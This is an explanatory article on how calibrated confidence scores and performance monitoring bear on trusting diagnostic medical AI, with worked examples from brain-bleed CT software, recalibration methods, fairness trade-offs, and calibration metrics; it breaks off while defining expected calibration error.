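# Calibrated Confidence Scores and Anomaly Logs as Evidence for Trusting Diagnostic AI

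## What a diagnostic AI system reports, and what there is to check

A diagnostic AI system is software that takes data about a patient, such as a scan, a heart tracing or a set of blood results, and returns a finding about disease. The finding may be a yes or no, a risk group, a measurement or a percentage. A common use is to move an urgent scan to the top of a radiologist's list. Engineers build nearly all recent systems by running thousands of past cases with known answers through a program and adjusting its internal settings until its outputs come close to those answers.

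In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most such software before a company may sell it, and keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on that list from September 1995 to June 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76.2%. The FDA added 18 entries in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

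Each of the 1,614 entries is one authorisation, so a new version of an old product can appear again. After merging such repeats, Alshahrani counted 1,195 distinct devices. About a quarter of the entries (399) are imaging machines with some AI function, such as ultrasound, CT and MR scanners, rather than diagnostic programs. An authorisation also does not show that anyone uses the product. The list has gaps because FDA finds entries mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms. FDA states on the list's web page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not comprehensive.

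### One scan, from the machine to the screen

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department after a fall, and the doctor orders a head CT scan to look for bleeding inside the skull. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) describes how software from Siemens Healthineers handles such a scan, and reports a test of the software on 2,960 head scans at the University Hospital of Würzburg.

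The scanner delivers a stack of about 180 slices, each a millimetre thick. The software finds five landmarks on the skull, uses them to correct for a tilted head, and removes the bone, which could interfere with detection. A set of neural networks then processes the brain in slices from two directions and determines whether a bleed is present. If they detect one, further networks classify the type of bleeding and mark its outline; otherwise, processing stops.

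To produce that yes or no, a network of this kind typically gives each scan a raw score, for example between 0 and 1, and the manufacturer picks a threshold above which a scan counts as positive. A scan scoring 0.37 counts as clear if the threshold is 0.5, but as a suspected bleed if it is 0.3. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms, so the manufacturer has to judge whether a missed bleed or a false alarm is worse.

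Very little of this reaches the clinician. The Siemens product displays a single image with the words "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed". The research prototype that Tombach and colleagues tested adds the type of bleed, its outline, and a confidence score between 50% and 100%. A rival product from Aidoc gives a yes or no and a heat map (a coloured overlay on the suspicious region). Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues ran it on 2,153 emergency scans in Geneva for *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026). The heat map is useful because a radiologist can look directly at the marked region and disagree. Many of the false alarms in Geneva were thickened membranes, calcium deposits or ordinary blood vessels, which a radiologist can recognise. But the product gave no figure for how likely its yes or no was to be right.

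### Counting right and wrong answers

Scoring a system requires a reference standard to compare its results with. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (Chen, Lu and Simonetti, 2023), a paper by three FDA statisticians, defines this as the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition. In Würzburg, the standard was the written radiology report, with a second look by another radiologist wherever the report and the software disagreed. The second look found 12 bleeds that the software had caught and the reports had missed. With a standard like this, a bleed that both the radiologists and the software missed counts as a correct all-clear.

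| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 294 | 101 | 395 |
| Software negative | 20 | 2,545 | 2,565 |
| Total | 314 | 2,646 | 2,960 |

The basic accuracy terms are all fractions from this table of the Würzburg results.

- Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition: 314 of 2,960, or 10.6%.
- Sensitivity is the share of bleeds that the software flags: 294 of 314, or 93.6%.
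- Specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it clears: 2,545 of 2,646, or 96.2%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right: 294 of 395, or 74.4%.

A clinician looking at a flagged scan needs to know how likely the flag is to be right, and this probability changes more from clinic to clinic than sensitivity or specificity does. At a clinic where only 2% of patients have a bleed, the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, will flag about 187 of the 200 bleeds in 10,000 scans. It will also flag about 374 of the 9,800 clear scans, so only about one flag in three will be right.

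*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* lists two studies of one product, Rapid ICH, whose positive predictive value was much lower in the sample with fewer bleeds. It was 95.6% in a sample where 158 of 308 scans showed a bleed, and 44.7% in a sample where 37 of 307 did. Lower prevalence explains only part of the drop, because specificity was also lower in the second sample (84.4% against 95.3%). With the first study's sensitivity and specificity but the second's prevalence, the predictive value would be about 74%. The rest of the drop comes from poorer performance, mostly the extra false alarms.

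The figure can vary even within one department using the same software, depending on why the doctor ordered the scan. In Geneva, 20.1% of patients sent for a suspected bleed had one, compared with 8.9% of those sent for a suspected blocked artery. Based on the rates that Pedrini and colleagues give for each group, I calculate that a flag was right about 79% of the time in the first group and about 63% in the second.

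All these fractions depend on where the manufacturer set the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled AUROC of 0.930 for research algorithms. AUROC measures only discrimination, the ability to rank patients with the disease above those without it. Halving every score a system produces would leave its AUROC unchanged, although a patient who had a score of 80% would now have one of 40%.

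### What the figure on the screen stands for

Products differ in what they display, and Chen and colleagues match each form of output to its own measures of accuracy. The fractions above are enough for a flag. Some products place the patient in a risk category. Qure.ai's software for chest CT, for example, measures calcium in the heart's arteries and assigns one of four risk groups, according to the company's statement *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026). Others give a predicted risk, like the software described in Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026), which uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over up to five years. Only this last form naturally allows a direct check of calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed frequency. For example, one can check whether about 3 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 3% go on to develop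 the disease.

A percentage on a screen may not be a predicted risk. The last step of a typical network converts its output to a number between 0 and 1, and a screen can show 0.87 as "87%" even if nobody has checked that 87 in 100 such patients have the disease. Developers often train on data with a high proportion of disease cases, because thousands of normal scans add little to training. In the Siemens training data, 35% of the subjects had a bleed, compared with 10.6% of the scans in Würzburg. Raw scores from a network trained this way will tend to be too high in ordinary use unless somebody rescales them.

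The Siemens prototype calculates its confidence score differently, by combining how close the prediction is to the threshold with the model's internal uncertainty. The developers express the result on a scale from 50% to 100%. The score applies to whichever answer the software gives, positive or negative, so a scan marked negative with 95% confidence is one where the software found no bleed and the result was not close. It does not mean a 95% chance of bleeding. Tombach and colleagues used the score to pick out doubtful cases. They tried treating every scan that scored below a cut-off as positive, so that a human would look at it, and settled on 60% as a useful cut-off. The score can identify doubtful cases without being a probability, and the way it is calculated does not guarantee that nine in ten findings marked 90% are right.

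A flag without a score can be easier to interpret than a percentage of unknown origin, because a hospital can count for itself how often positive and negative results are right. In Würzburg, a positive result meant a 74% chance of a bleed, and a negative result meant a chance of just under 1%.

### The argument for relying on an output

When a clinician lets a score of 90% count as 90%, she is relying on an argument, whether or not she ever spells it out:

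1. The score matches observed frequencies in patients like these.
2. This patient is like them.
3. Records show that both of these still hold.

Conclusion: the output deserves the weight its score implies.

If a system is well calibrated, 70% is the right amount of confidence to have in an output it scores at 70%. This doesn't show that the output is correct, since about three in ten such outputs will be wrong.

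Any of the three premises can fail while the other two appear to hold. For example, a system may rank patients very well but give them inaccurate confidence scores. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, describe calibration as a frequent point of failure when predictive models are applied to new data.

The second premise depends on what "like" means. In Geneva, the Aidoc software found 84% of all bleeds. It found 97.7% of those where several types of bleeding occurred together, but only two of the eight chronic bleeds under the skull's lining, which show up less brightly on CT. Eight cases are too few for a firm rate, but the 84% still describes neither group of patients well. A patient can also differ from the test population in many other ways, such as having a blurred scan or metal left by earlier surgery.

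As for the third premise, both software and patients change. On the same 996 scans in Würzburg, the early Siemens prototype caught 77.7% of the bleeds and the later one caught 88.3%, while specificity fell from 97.5% to 95.1%. A hospital needs to know which version produced an output to know which figures apply. On the remaining scans from the same hospital and the same model of scanner, the later version caught 203 of 211 bleeds, or 96%. Some of the gap between 88.3% and 96% may be luck, but it suggests that a good result on one batch of patients is a weak basis for assuming similar results on the next.

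### Where the evidence comes from

Tests before sale bear mostly on the first premise. In a good test, according to Chen and colleagues, the manufacturer freezes the software and then runs it on patients whose data weren't used to develop it, ideally from several hospitals in different places. Testing on leftover cases from the training hospitals tends to make the system look more accurate than it is, and a strict quality filter can do the same. Chen and colleagues imagine two phone apps for skin disease with identical diagnostic software, one of which rejects more photographs as too poor to read. That app will look more accurate because some of the photographs it rejects are really just hard cases. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how many cases the filter rejected and recalculating accuracy as if the software had got all of them wrong.

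Outsiders can't easily tell how much testing of this quality has taken place. FDA notes that the public summaries leave out most of what a company may submit. Of the authorisations that Alshahrani counted, 96.2% came through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports a study of the 1,357 AI devices that FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Of these, 34 had links to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three for outcomes such as death or readmission. The outcome figure doesn't show how many devices have accurate confidence scores, because a score can match observed frequencies perfectly in software that doesn't help patients. The trial figure is more relevant, though it leaves out retrospective studies like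 the one in Würzburg. There are independent retrospective studies for brain bleeds, and Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) add another in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, with 4,027 consecutive scans from a Swedish hospital, but they too describe independent validation as limited.

Signals shown with each case, such as the Siemens confidence score, bear on the second premise because they concern the patient at hand. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes another, built at Stanford, that needs no access to the inside of the commercial product. The team trained five separate models to find brain bleeds, and the signal is the percentage of them that agree with the main system. Here too the percentage is not a probability, so 80% means only that four of the five models gave the same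 answer as the main system. In the team's analysis of nearly 3,000 scans, warnings about low agreement improved accuracy for scans that the main system had flagged, however common bleeds were. For scans it had cleared, in places where bleeds are rare, the false warnings often outweighed the gain. A signal of this kind therefore needs its own testing before anyone relies on it.

The evidence for the third premise comes from monitoring devices in use, and there is less of it than for the other premises. The Congressional Research Service, in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), describes American device regulation as an evaluation at one point in time, based on the expectation that the device will change little afterwards. Fang and colleagues report that most monitoring of radiology AI is still manual review of a small number of past cases. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a nonprofit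 that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices in American hospitals, with public dashboards that draw on 12 months of real-world data. It will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027.

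## What it means for a score to be calibrated, and how calibration is lost

The usual formal definition of calibration, as *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (2021) gives it, is that each score equals the share of patients with that score who have the disease:

P(disease | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The vertical bar means "among patients with". The condition has to hold at 5% as well as at 80%.

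### The chance of disease and the chance of being right

Much of the research on neural networks uses a different condition. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compare the network's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) calls this top-label calibration and describes it as weaker than full calibration but more practical to test. The confidence score in the Siemens prototype has the same form, since it applies to whichever answer the software gives.

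A system can meet the top-label condition perfectly and still be wrong about the chance of disease. Suppose a system gives 200 patients only two different scores:

| Score for disease | Answer | Confidence in the answer | Patients | Patients with the disease | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Disease | 90% | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | No disease | 90% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The system is 90% confident in each of its 200 answers, and 180 of them (90%) are correct. But only 80% of the cases with a disease score of 90% have the disease, and none of those with a score of 10% do. The two errors cancel out in the top-label check because it pools the positive and negative answers.

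With only two possible answers, if the disease score is calibrated and the system always picks the likelier answer, its confidence is calibrated too. With more than two, the top-label check covers only the confidence in the likeliest answer. A skin program might give a spot a 70% chance of being a harmless mole and a 20% chance of being melanoma. The check would cover only the 70%, even though the decision to do a biopsy may depend on the 20%.

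Calzone, a free software tool that the FDA published in May 2026, can test the calibration of the top answer alone or of each disease in turn against all the other answers. A manufacturer's claim of good calibration is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which check it refers to.

### Four levels of calibration

Even when a score estimates the chance of disease, "calibrated" can mean several things. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

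| Level | What has to hold | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average score equals the share of patients with the disease | Scores may be too high for some patients and too low for others |
| Weak | The calibration intercept is 0 and the calibration slope is 1 | Scores may be off in a more complicated pattern, for example too high only in the middle |
| Moderate | Among patients with the same score, the share with the disease equals the score | Different kinds of patients who share a score may have different risks |
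| Strong | The score is right for every combination of the patient characteristics that the model uses | Characteristics that the model doesn't use may still matter |

The intercept and slope in the second row describe a straight line fitted to predict the true log-odds of disease from the log-odds of the score. The odds of a disease are its probability divided by the probability of not having it, so 20% is odds of 0.25 and 50% is odds of 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme. With a slope of 0.63 and no other error, patients with a score of 90% have the disease about 80% of the time, and patients with a score of 10% have it about 20% of the time. The intercept measures whether scores are too high or too low overall. In Van Calster's version a negative value means too high, but *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine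 learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024) treats a positive intercept as a sign of overestimation.

A standard regression model is always weakly calibrated on the patients used to build it, with a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, even if it is badly specified. In one simulation, Van Calster and colleagues built a model on 10,000 patients but left out a strong interaction between two predictors. The intercept and slope were perfect, but a curve of observed against predicted risk showed clear errors.

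Moderate calibration, which is the formal definition at the start of this section, is useful for making decisions. Suppose a doctor treats anyone whose risk is at least 20%, which implies that she considers one correct treatment worth four unnecessary ones. She sees 100 patients with a score of 25%. If the score is calibrated, she treats 25 patients who need it and 75 who don't, for a net gain of 25 − 75/4, or 6.25. If only 10 of them have the disease, the result is 10 − 90/4, or −12.5, and she would have done better to treat nobody. Van Calster and colleagues prove that, measured this way, acting on a moderately calibrated score is never worse on average than treating everyone or treating no one, which weak calibration does not guarantee.

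Strong calibration, in which every patient gets the right risk for someone with exactly their characteristics, would be better still but can't be achieved in practice. In the simulations, four predictors with three possible values each gave 81 combinations. In a sample of 100 patients, many combinations contained a single person, for whom the observed rate could only be 0% or 100%. Building the model on 10,000 patients and testing it on another 10,000 still left visible errors, and the match was near perfect only with 10 million patients for each step. The simulations also gave the model the correct mathematical form, which nobody knows for a real disease, and real predictors contain measurement error. The problem is worse with CT scans because no two are identical, so there is no group of matching patients to count.

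### Useless but calibrated, accurate but miscalibrated

A program could ignore the scan and give every patient in the Würzburg study a score of 10.6%, the share of scans that showed a bleed. It would be moderately calibrated, because 10.6% of the patients who receive its only score have a bleed. It would also be useless, with an AUROC of 0.5. The guarantee about decisions holds here only because the doctor would treat everyone or no one, which she could have done without the program.

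The opposite failure, good ranking with inaccurate risk estimates, is more common and harder to notice. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk scores in heart surgery, points out that two models with nearly identical ROC curves can differ sharply in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British tools for predicting heart disease and stroke over ten years, both tested on 2 million patients. The NICE Framingham model ranked patients very slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 compared with 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, but it overestimated their risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

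A model can also rank cases very well and still be poorly calibrated. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* (2026) describes a model with an AUROC of about 0.96 whose highest predicted risks were too extreme, even after an attempt to correct them. The paper attributes this to class-weighted training, in which developers make cases from the rarer class count for more so that the model learns to recognise them.

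Researchers often don't check calibration. Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, reviewed research on AI for joint replacement and confirmed that 27 of 172 core papers reported calibration. The true number may be somewhat higher, since this counts only confirmed cases. Some of the papers also covered tasks, such as measuring an implant, that may not involve a probability to calibrate.

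### Calibrated overall, wrong for a group

Moderate calibration averages over everyone with the same score, so it can hide large differences in risk between groups. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 20%, and 200 of them have the disease. The score matches the overall rate, but the risk could still differ by age. If 800 of the patients are under 65 and 120 of them have the disease, the risk for that group is 15%. The other 80 cases are among the 200 older patients, whose risk is 40%.

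The remedy is to test calibration within each group that might differ. The malnutrition study did this for a model already in use in a large health system, comparing patients by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance. The statistical tests corrected for the number of comparisons, because with enough groups some will look miscalibrated by chance. Dividing patients too finely also leaves groups too small to measure.

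*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) compared calibration across groups of patients and images. It tested models built on MedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text, and found every one miscalibrated to some degree. In one public collection of X-rays, the model for collapsed lungs was overconfident in general, though slightly less so for patients who already had a chest drain. In a second collection, the model for collapsed lungs was worst calibrated on images from one X-ray machine, while results were similar for men and women. The machine result is hard to interpret because that group also had the fewest patients with a collapsed lung, and the study notes that the number of positive cases visibly affected its curves.

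#### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

When a disease is more common in one group than another, a score generally cannot be calibrated in every group and also make errors at the same rate in every group, though it seems reasonable to want both. Two papers on tools that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend proved versions of this result, and the same mathematics applies to disease.

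Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give medical testing as one of their examples. They consider three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. Patients with the disease have the same average score in each group.
3. Patients without the disease have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold together only if the disease is equally common in both groups or if the system predicts perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Call the prevalence in a group π, the average score of patients with the disease x, and the average score of patients without it y. If the score is calibrated, its average over the whole group must equal the prevalence:

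π = πx + (1 − π)y, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × π/(1 − π).

If two groups have the same x and y but different π, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a related result for yes-or-no flags. Her version concerns positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, and she links it to the error rates:

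False positive rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

Suppose 20% of patients in one group and 9% in another have a brain bleed, roughly like the Geneva patients sent for a suspected bleed and those sent for a suspected blocked artery. Suppose also that in both groups the software finds 90% of bleeds (its sensitivity) and 75% of its flags are right (its positive predictive value). Per 1,000 patients in the first group, 60 of its 240 flags are false, so 7.5% of the patients without a bleed get a false alarm. In the second group, 27 of its 108 flags are false, and the rate is 3.0%. Making the false alarm rates equal would mean giving up equal sensitivity or equal predictive value.

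Chouldechova also notes that a calibrated score can still have different predictive values in different groups, because the patients above the threshold may have higher scores in one group than in the other. So a difference in false alarms or in predictive value doesn't by itself show that a score is miscalibrated.

Neither paper says which condition to give up. There is a good case for keeping calibration within groups when doctors read the score as a probability. Without it, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a doctor has reason to treat the same score differently depending on the patient's group. But healthy patients in the group with more disease then get more false alarms, and possibly more unnecessary tests.

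### When the disease becomes rarer or more common

A score can be calibrated where the manufacturer tested it and badly wrong at the next hospital, simply because fewer patients there have the disease. This is prevalence shift, and under one assumption its effect follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of disease given the score = odds of disease before the score × likelihood ratio.

A score's likelihood ratio is how many times as often it occurs in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If a score of 50% is calibrated in a population where 20% have the disease, the odds before the score are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and the odds given the score are 0.50/0.50 = 1, so the likelihood ratio is 4. In a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, the odds before the score are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by the same likelihood ratio gives odds of about 0.082, so a patient whose displayed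 score is still 50% has about a 7.5% probability of disease.

The same calculation for other scores shows that the error is large almost everywhere:

| Score, calibrated at 20% prevalence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of disease at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 36 | 42% |
| 99% | 396 | 89% |

The assumption is that sick patients get the same spread of scores in both places, that healthy patients do too, and that only the mix of sick and healthy changes. This is reasonable if the two clinics see the same disease at the same stage, with similar scanners. It often fails because other things tend to change along with prevalence. Patients who see a doctor about symptoms are likely to have more aggressive disease than patients found by screening, as *Against reflexive recalibration* notes, and advanced disease may be easier to detect. Of the two samples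 tested with Rapid ICH, the one with fewer bleeds also had a lower specificity, so its healthy patients were not getting the same spread of scores as those in the other sample.

A study of narrowed heart arteries shows how misleading the formula can be when the assumption fails. Developers built a model on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, where 31% had the condition. Researchers then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had it, and the scores were much too high. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper gives the calibration intercept as −1.04, which means the odds needed multiplying by about 0.35. The slope was 0.63, so the scores were also too extreme. Adjusting for the higher prevalence with Bayes' rule would have made the scores worse, because it would have multiplied the odds by about 1.7.

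The same paper lists several other causes of poor calibration. The patients or their treatment may change over the years. A hospital may measure something differently, for example with another laboratory kit. The developers may also have used a model too complex for their data, so that it learned chance patterns in the original sample. This is called overfitting, and it usually makes the scores too extreme.

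#### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known failure of this kind involved a model that continuously scored hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, offered the model to its customers, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found poor calibration and an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

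In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Correcting the scores would not have been enough, because a model with an AUROC of 0.63 does a poor job of separating higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

### Why neural networks became overconfident

Scores can also be miscalibrated without any change of hospital. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that neural networks of the time gave confidence scores much higher than their accuracy, while older, smaller networks did not. On a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network, compared with 4.9 points for a five-layer network of a 1990s design.

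One explanation for overconfidence is the way networks are trained. For each training case, the network receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right answer. The penalty is 0.105 for a probability of 90% and 0.010 for 99%. A large network soon gets nearly all its training cases right, but training continues to raise its confidence from 90% towards 100% because this still lowers the penalty. On new cases, the network makes more mistakes than it did in training, but its confidence stays high.

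The training record of one network fits this account. Late in training, its error rate on test photographs fell from 29% to 27%, but the penalty on the same photographs rose. The network was getting better at choosing answers but worse at estimating how likely they were to be right. Guo and colleagues also found larger gaps in networks that were deeper or wider, and in networks trained with less weight decay, which discourages extreme internal settings. They say they can't claim that any of these factors causes the problem.

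Some later networks did not follow this pattern. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models in 2021 and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated. The best-calibrated families used newer designs, such as the vision transformer, instead of the convolutional design Guo and colleagues had tested. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on images similar to the training data, though larger models were better calibrated on images unlike that data. Increasing the training data from 1.3 million to 300 million images improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration.

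These tests all used everyday photographs, and their encouraging results may not carry over to medicine. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans, and suggests that calibration methods developed for natural images may not generalise well to medical ones. The MedCLIP models for chest X-rays were overconfident in 2026, as was a network that Pakravan (2026) tested in *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning*. That network used brain scans to identify people with cocaine use disorder and was right 80% of the time, but it gave some of its wrong answers with up to 95% confidence. The study had only 138 participants, too few to estimate the overconfidence precisely. Still, neither a network's accuracy nor its date is a good enough reason to assume that its scores are calibrated.

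### Repairing the scores

Recalibration converts each score the network produces into a better calibrated one without changing the network. Most methods learn the conversion from cases with known answers that the network didn't train on. Those cases should come from the population where the system will be used. The methods differ mainly in how flexibly they can adjust the scores, and the more flexible ones need more data.

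**Intercept update.** This adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. In Innsbruck, the multiplier of 0.35 would turn a score of 60% into 35%. Of the methods that learn from patients, this one needs the least data because it estimates only one number. However, it fixes only the average score. *Against reflexive recalibration* cites two models of dementia risk that, after an intercept update, still gave scores that were too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk patients.

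**Platt scaling** multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can correct scores that are too extreme as well as those that are too high. It restores weak calibration, but not necessarily moderate calibration. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without for measuring an intercept and slope, and this is a sensible rough minimum for correcting them too. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 100 patients with the disease requires collecting about 5,000 cases.

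**Temperature scaling** divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before the last step turns them into probabilities. With two possible answers and a temperature of 2, a score of 90% becomes 75% and a score of 99% becomes 91%. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy in their 110-layer network from 16.5 points to 1.3. Fitting the temperature took a fraction of a second and used 5,000 held-out photographs, though estimating one number may take fewer.

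Temperature scaling can't correct for a shift in prevalence, a weakness that matters in medicine. With two possible answers, it leaves a score of 50% at 50% whatever the temperature, but in the example worked out above, that score should have become 7.5%. Correcting the shift requires a conversion that moves all the scores in the same direction.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower probability, and fits a step function to the observed frequencies. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with scores around 60% have the disease, but only 20 of 100 with scores around 70%. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives all 200 patients a probability of 25%. With enough data it can correct almost any pattern of error, but in a small sample the steps follow chance variation. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 200 patients with the disease and 200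 without for drawing a flexible calibration curve, and a flexible correction probably needs at least as many. On the 110-layer network, isotonic regression reduced the gap to 5.0 points, a smaller reduction than the simpler temperature scaling achieved.

More flexibility can make calibration worse. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which requires estimating about 10,000 numbers for 100 categories. It overfitted the held-out photographs and increased the gap from 16.5 points to 25.5.

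**Prevalence adjustment** applies Bayes' rule, as in the table above. It is the only method here that doesn't need patients with known diagnoses from the new hospital, only a good estimate of how common the disease is there. But the score must already be calibrated at some known prevalence, and the distribution of scores among sick and among healthy patients must be the same in both places. The method suits models that developers deliberately trained on extra disease cases. For example, if a score of 50% were calibrated on training data with 35% bleeds, like Siemens's, it would mean about an 18% chance of a bleed at Würzburg's prevalence of 10.6%. FDA's Calzone tool includes methods for this adjustment, with a warning that the tool's results can mislead if the test data don't represent the intended patients.

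#### Why the ranking stays the same

None of these methods makes a system materially better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. When there are two possible answers, each method keeps patients in the same order (Platt scaling does so as long as its multiplier is positive, as it will be for any useful system). AUROC therefore stays the same, except that isotonic regression can change it slightly by creating ties. When there are many possible answers, temperature scaling can also reorder patients a little, though it never changes which answer the network ranks first for a patient. Fitting a separate correction for each group of patients can change the order between groups, but not within them.

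Improving the ranking requires changing the model itself. The researchers in Innsbruck re-estimated the weight of every predictor in the heart model, and calibration improved. This is feasible for a regression with few predictors and thousands of local patients, but a hospital that buys a neural network as a finished product usually can't do it.

#### What recalibration takes for granted

Recalibration adjusts scores to match the labels (the recorded answers), so it is only as good as those labels. Penso (2025) argues in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that existing methods assume clean labels, which medical imaging often lacks. Physicians disagree about the same image, and some datasets use labels extracted from written reports by software that sometimes misreads them. If the labels miss a fifth of the bleeds, a recalibrated score will be too low, but it will look perfectly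 calibrated when tested against the same labels.

Knowing why the scores were wrong also helps before correcting them. *Against reflexive recalibration* describes a model of seven-year risk for heart disease, diabetes and related conditions that predicted too much disease in an Australian study. Its developers had defined cardiovascular disease differently from the Australian researchers. A new intercept could make the average predicted risk match the Australian rate, but the model would still rank patients by their risk of a somewhat different disease.

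## How calibration is measured

Checking calibration requires a set of patients who each have a score and a known diagnosis. Many metrics compare the scores with the diagnoses and summarize the result as a number, but different metrics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. In an invented example of this disagreement, a system scores 1,000 patients using only three different values.

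| Score | Patients | Expected with the disease | Observed with the disease | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 32 | 4% |
| 40% | 150 | 60 | 30 | 20% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 145 | 92 | 9.2% |

The expected number is the score multiplied by the number of patients. All three scores are too high. The error is one percentage point for the 800 low-risk patients and 30 points for the 50 patients doctors are most likely to treat.

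### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram, which statisticians usually call a calibration plot, has predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. The example gives three points, at (0.05, 0.04), (0.40, 0.20) and (0.90, 0.60). Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high, and points above it mean they are too low.

Real systems give nearly every patient a different score, so researchers can't simply count outcomes among patients with the same score. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe two solutions. One is to sort patients by score, divide them into 5 or 10 equal groups, and plot one point per group. The other is to fit a smooth curve to the individual outcomes. They prefer the curve because a group can contain patients with very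 different scores. If the patients in the example were divided into five equal groups, four would contain only patients with a score of 5%, and the fifth would contain everyone else. The fifth group would have an average score of 52.5% and an observed frequency of 30%, so the largest visible gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 22.5.

A plot shows where the errors are and in which direction they go, which no single number can do. Its weakness is that a point based on 50 patients looks as solid as one based on 800. The usual approximation for a 95% interval around the 60% is

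0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50),

which runs from about 46% to 74%. A score of 90% is clearly too high for these patients, but the right figure could be one half or nearly three quarters. For the 800 patients with a score of 5%, the interval runs from 2.6% to 5.4%. This includes 5%, so the data don't show that the lowest score is wrong at all. A calibration plot without intervals or patient counts leaves the reader unable to make either judgement.

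### Averaging the gaps

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the measure that machine-learning papers report most often. It was the "average gap" in the 2017 tests of overconfident networks. For groups k = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |pₖ − oₖ|,

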